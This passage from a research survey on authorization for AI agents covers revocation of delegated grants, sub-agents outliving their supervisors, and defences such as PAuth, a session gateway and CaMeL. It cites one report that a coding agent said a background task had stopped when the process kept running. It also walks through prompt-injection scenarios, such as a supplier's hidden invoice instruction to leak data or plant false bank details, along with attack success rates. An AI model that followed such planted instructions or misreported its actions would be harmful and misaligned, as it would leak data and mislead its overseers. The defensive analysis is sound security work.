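where reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some path leads to. In other words, an agent loses authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn delegation. The assistant and the finance agent therefore lose access to the invoices, but the helper keeps it through the auditors.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows that they ran in LangGraph. They replayed 1,960 withdrawals and compared the rule with two common methods:

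- Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. In 320 cases a shared agent still had another source of authority, and this method cut it off every time.
- Cancelling only the agents within one organisation gave the right result in 49.0%. It failed in all 880 cases where an agent at another organisation should have lost access.

They chose the workflows themselves, so these percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

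When several delegators withdraw at once, the program has to remove all the withdrawn delegations before it looks for surviving paths. If Alice and the auditors both withdraw, for example, the helper should lose access. But a program that handles each withdrawal separately finds each time that the other path still exists, so it never cancels the helper's access. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

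Working out who loses authority took 2.15 milliseconds in a graph of 2,000 agents, and checking the signed evidence took about 464 milliseconds. A service does this once, when it learns of a withdrawal, rather than at every call. Liu and colleagues did not measure how long a service takes to learn of a withdrawal, which could easily matter more. The rule also assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so a payment that needs approval from both Alice and her manager would require a different rule.

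Zhou and Zhang's survey cites the rule as a way to keep shared agents working, but the rule also creates a new opening for a confused deputy. After Alice withdraws her grant, the helper could finish her summary with the auditors' permission, and the document store would not detect a problem. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes to prevent this by recording which grant each job relies on. The helper could move a job to the auditors' grant only through an explicit, recorded step, and only if that grant was sufficient by itself.

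### Work that is already under way

Suppose Alice asks the finance agent to pay a supplier, and the agent schedules the payment for midnight. At 18:00 she cancels the task. The agent confirms the cancellation, the authorization server revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. The payment can still go out at midnight, because the payment service has already accepted the instruction and may not check the token again.

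Zhu and Wang use a similar case to argue that none of these three signs proves that the authority is gone. In both MCP and A2A, cancelling a task is a request that the other side tries to carry out, with no guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. Their own protocol works like this:

1. The company keeps a version number for Alice's grant and raises it when she withdraws. Nobody can issue new authority under the old number.
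2. Every service that could still act on the grant installs a "fence", a rule that refuses operations under the old number even if it accepted them for later.
3. Each service reports what it had already carried out and what is still waiting. A coordinator matches the messages that services sent each other, in case one is still in transit.
4. The coordinator reports that the grant can have no further effect, that it still can, or that it doesn't know. A service that fails to answer always leads to "doesn't know".

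In the tests, scheduled operations still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only raised the version number. Installing the fence as well blocked them, even in a run where the system restarted partway through. The tests used no real outside services. A service with no fence and no way to check for pending work would leave Alice with "doesn't know" indefinitely, and many existing services may be like that.

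### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping an agent may not stop the agents and programs it started. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes failures in which sub-agents keep running after their supervisor has ended.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found a related fault in coding agents. When Claude Code tried to stop a background task, it reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the task. The same tests showed that sub-agents inherit their parents' permissions. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could, so a sub-agent that keeps running after its parent stops may have all of the parent's access.

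One remedy is to make a parent agent responsible for shutting down its child agents. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system in which the parent stops its children and waits for them to finish before reporting that it has exited. This works for an orderly shutdown, but a parent that crashes can't stop its children.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which cover that case because they work only while the child agent can show recent proof that its parent is still running. If the document store accepted proofs up to a minute old, a helper would lose access within a minute of its finance agent crashing, even if the helper itself ran all night. However, a network fault between the two agents would also cut off a helper that was doing what Alice wanted.

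## Misuse within the limits of a valid grant

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise November's invoices and email the summary to her manager, Carol. The finance agent receives a token that permits only reading the November folder and sending email. A dishonest supplier has hidden an instruction in one of the invoices. The instruction might get the agent to also send the summary to the supplier, or to write in the summary that the supplier's bank account has changed. The document store and the mail service would accept every call, because the token permits them all.

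A token that constrains arguments could make Carol the only permitted recipient, but someone has to work out that limit from Alice's sentence before issuing the token. Even with that limit, Carol could receive the false bank details and use them for a real payment.

Narrow tokens leave three gaps here. Alice's sentence doesn't specify which calls it permits, calls that are each permitted can do harm together, and text from outsiders can supply the arguments for a permitted call.

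### From a sentence to a grant

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, which also includes the amount and the recipient. OAuth scopes cover only operators. A company can cap transfers at $500, but when a user asks an agent to pay $100, the cap still lets the agent pay $499. Finer scopes don't fully solve this, because some values aren't known yet when the user consents. The amount in "Pay a quarter of my balance", for example, isn't known until the bank reports the balance.

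Their system, PAuth, treats the task itself as the grant. In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. The model sees the task and the tool descriptions, but no outside data that could contain an injection.
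3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the calls that this bank should expect. The result is called a slice. Chase's slice permits a transfer to the Citi card of a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, if that balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the call that produced the value.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

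If an injection leads the agent to request $301 or name a different recipient, the call doesn't match the slice. Chase then asks the user whether to go ahead.

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo to 100 tasks and wrote 634 unwanted calls, which changed a value, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. It let only 71 of the 100 tasks run without further approval in their original wording. One of the other 29 asked the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" without naming the channels. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, PAuth let all 100 run without further approval.

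These results depend on a correct translation in step 2. GPT-4.1 translated every task correctly, and two of the researchers checked the slices by hand. But the rewritten tasks were mostly clear and self-contained, and Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, so the test leaves out much of what makes ordinary language hard to turn into a grant. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), another test of task-limited permissions, doesn't test translation because its researchers specified the permitted actions and resources for each task themselves.

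A bad translation usually fails safely. If the model can't produce a valid program in three attempts, the server authorizes nothing. If the program omits a call, the user gets an unnecessary approval request. Sharma and colleagues argue that a wrong program would rarely permit an attack, because its values would have to match the attacker's account and amount by coincidence.

That argument works for random errors, but less well when an outsider can influence a value the program looks up. One of their published slices covers the request to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". It finds the first incoming payment of 10.00 and permits a refund to the sender, without checking that the sender is the friend. If a stranger had also sent 10.00, the slice could permit a refund to the stranger instead. The stranger would gain nothing, but a slice that took a supplier's account number from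 the latest invoice could lose real money. The document store's signature would prove that the number came from the invoice, but not that it was correct.

For Alice's email, PAuth could restrict the recipient to Carol's address if Alice provided it. If she wrote only "my manager", the agent could look up the address and put it into a revised task for her to confirm, but she would have to notice if it was wrong. The summary is harder to restrict because a slice represents anything a model writes with a placeholder that no actual text can match, so the mail service would have to ask Alice to approve the email.

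Each server has to do its own translation, which costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task. Each server also receives the full text of the task, so Alice's mail provider would learn what she had asked the agent to do with her invoices.

A grant can also match a plan exactly and still be too broad for the task. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes records locally with one that sends them to an outside analysis service. The second plan requires permission to disclose the records, although the task itself doesn't. They suggest that an agent should first look for a good enough plan within its existing grant and request more authority only if it finds none.

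### Permitted actions that do harm together

Reading a confidential invoice and sending an email to someone outside the company may each be routine, but together they can leak the invoice. A check that examines one call at a time can't detect this. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway that records what an agent has done during a session and checks each new call against that history. The gateway refuses any call that would complete a forbidden combination of actions. It also enforces session-wide limits, including caps on irreversible actions, total potential damage and the number of times agents may delegate. A helper agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, so delegating doesn't reset the limits.

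Some forbidden combinations are pairs, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside. Others are longer. For example, an agent could read a document, write its contents to another file and then send that file to a colleague. Each pair of these steps might be allowed, so the gateway needs a rule that covers all three.

Muruaga proves that if every outcome the company wants to prevent requires both actions in at least one forbidden pair, then no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. To complete a pair, the agent has to take one action after the other. By then the first action is in the history, so the gateway refuses the second.

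The proof requires three things:

- *X* must be complete. If the company forgets an outcome, the result doesn't cover it.
- The gateway must decide on one call at a time. Otherwise one helper could get approval to read while another got approval to send.
- *X* must stay the same throughout the session.

Alice's request is difficult because it needs both reading and sending. Muruaga lets a task lift the ban on a pair of actions if the task explicitly authorizes both, and the proof then covers only the pairs still banned. If Carol works at the company, the gateway can treat internal and external email as different actions and continue to forbid external email. If Carol is an outside accountant, the ban must be lifted, which removes the protection against a leak by email.

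Muruaga tested the gateway on InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The InjecAgent test used no live model and checked whether the gateway would refuse a fixed attack call, so the attack success rate without the gateway is 100% by design. In AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injections.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
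|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, leaking data | 75% to 100%, depending on the type of task | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The first assumption matters in practice, because successful data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9% when Muruaga removed a single pair from *X*. Each direct-harm attack that succeeded used one harmful action that the grant permitted, and a rule about combinations can't stop a single action. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same kind of action as the user's own task, usually creating a calendar event, and the other four exploited a pair missing from *X*.

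The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. For banking tasks, the completion rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusal and to 58.8% with simulated approval.

Muruaga also designed 23 attacks on the gateway itself. One successful attack read the data in one session and sent it in another, which worked because the history ends with the session. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions would be vulnerable to this attack.

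Companies can also define forbidden combinations incorrectly. Suresh and Gao built an analyser for AgentCap, whose policies can contain similar rules. In their own customer-service policy, it found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because the action's prerequisite conflicted with a forbidden combination.

When several agents work at once, their separate budgets can add up to more than the task permits, as with Prakash's spending limits. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent check the shared limit and reserve part of it in one indivisible step before it acts. If a purchase request times out, the reservation should stay in place until the seller confirms whether the sale went through, because a second attempt might buy a second item.

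### Permissions attached to data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses the gap in which an outsider's text supplies the arguments of a call. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", although its capabilities are labels on data and not references in Hardy's sense. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, but never reads untrusted data. A second model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For Alice, the plan might be:

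```
invoices = read_invoices("2026-11")
summary  = ask_second_model("Summarise these invoices", invoices)
send_email("carol@company.example", summary)
```

The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Carol's address | Alice's request | anyone |
| The invoices | suppliers, through the document store | accounts department |
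| The summary | suppliers, through the document store and the second model | accounts department |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the labels on the arguments. A policy for `send_email` might require that the address come from a trusted source and that its owner be allowed to read the text. Both conditions are met here, so the email goes to Carol.

The supplier's instruction can't add a second email, because the model that reads it has no tools. If the plan had taken the address from an invoice, the label would show that it came from a supplier, and the policy would block the call. But the policy has to allow suppliers' text in a summary of their invoices, so the false bank details still reach Carol.

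Separating the two models therefore protects the plan better than it protects the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the separation fixes which calls run and in what order, but hostile text can still affect the calls' arguments and the conditions in the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and keeps untrusted text out of the instructions agents give each other, but untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan runs. If Alice's plan tells the payment agent to pay any overdue invoice, a supplier can trigger a payment by writing "overdue" on an invoice.

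CaMeL's policies also block a lot of ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67% and attributes many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted input as equally risky. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In another 22, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In 17 more, CaMeL's policies and the researchers' own checks both blocked the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on banking tasks, so a completion rate for CaMeL means little without the settings.

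Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leave a public label on a variable that reveals secret data. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if an account balance is low. CaMeL updates the label on `rich` only if that change happens. When the balance is high, `rich` keeps its public label even though it now reveals something about the balance. The program can then send an email that depends on `rich`.

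The programming language LLMbda tracks labels through the whole program, and its guarantees have been proved in the proof checker Lean. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This is the best evidence so far that agents can track data without losing so much usefulness, though it covers only banking. Like the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied, LLMbda relies on programmers to endorse the right data.

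Labels help only if they are correct when the policy reads them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested attacks that pass off untrusted data as trusted. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading agent defences, which had limited the success rate of ordinary injected instructions to 0.7% or less.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they also cannot enforce rules about order, such as "get approval before isolating a computer from the network". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans in a security-team scenario, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds but does not measure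 how often CaMeL fails. One of CaMeLoT's sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted data, which would block ordinary invoice payments, as full provenance tracking does.

Tallam and Miller point out that a hidden line in a document, such as an instruction to forward the file to an outside address, can reappear in the summary, where a reader may follow it. They propose scanning each answer for suspicious instructions and addresses before anyone sees it, but report no test of this against attacks. A changed account number would be hard to catch this way because it looks like any other.

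### What a person can usefully approve

All these systems sometimes fall back on asking a person for approval. Muruaga's gateway scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data is, and it requires approval above a set score. Each approval covers one exact action, as in SUDP, and the gateway accepts it only once.

The request also has to show the details Alice needs to catch the supplier's changes. If she sees only "Allow the finance agent to send email?", she will probably agree, since she asked for an email. She would need to see the full address, where it came from, the exact text, and which passages came from which invoice. Zhou and Zhang add that a request should explain what extra access it would give and whether the task could be done less intrusively. Even then, Alice would notice the false bank details only if she knew the real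 ones or looked them up.

Frequent requests may lead people to approve without reading. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. To approve each call separately, users would have to check intermediate values they never specified. Sharma and colleagues say that users respond by turning on automatic approval, and Tallam and Miller warn of "prompt fatigue". Both claims are plausible, but neither group measured how people respond to requests from agents. Muruaga's figure of 8.6 points does not account for fatigue, because software played the role of approver.

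If people do approve by habit, fewer requests should be safer. Tallam and Miller would skip confirmation for low-risk reading, ask for a light confirmation when a change uses untrusted data, and require stronger approval for payments and external email. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. But a grouped request is longer, so Alice may read it less carefully.

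### Whether narrowing removes the confused deputy

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that capability discipline removes the confused-deputy problem by construction. In this design, an agent has only the permissions shared by every party in its delegation chain, so Bob can't get another region's invoices, however the model behaves.

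Narrowing permissions along the delegation chain doesn't stop the supplier, who is outside the chain, because Alice, the assistant and the finance agent are all allowed to send email. Tallam accepts part of this point, acknowledging that the architecture governs what an agent may do, not what its model "is induced to say". Tallam's software passed its own tests of narrowing, but Tallam hasn't yet run the full system against a live agent benchmark.

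The opposing view is that when text can persuade the component that decides what to do, narrow permissions only reduce the damage. The formal results on capabilities support this view, since they give no guarantee when an attacker supplies a value and the deputy chooses where to use it. Muruaga's tests also support it, as 60.4% of direct-harm attacks succeeded by staying within the grant.

For agents that read text from strangers, the opposing view seems closer to the truth. "By construction" describes Hardy's repaired compiler well, because the customer supplies the file and the compiler's code determines what to do with it. In the finance agent, the model decides what to do after reading the supplier's invoice. CaMeL moves that decision to a model that never sees the invoice, which is better than only narrowing the token. Its summary still relies partly on the supplier's words, and Carol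 can discover that the bank details are false only by checking them against the company's own records.
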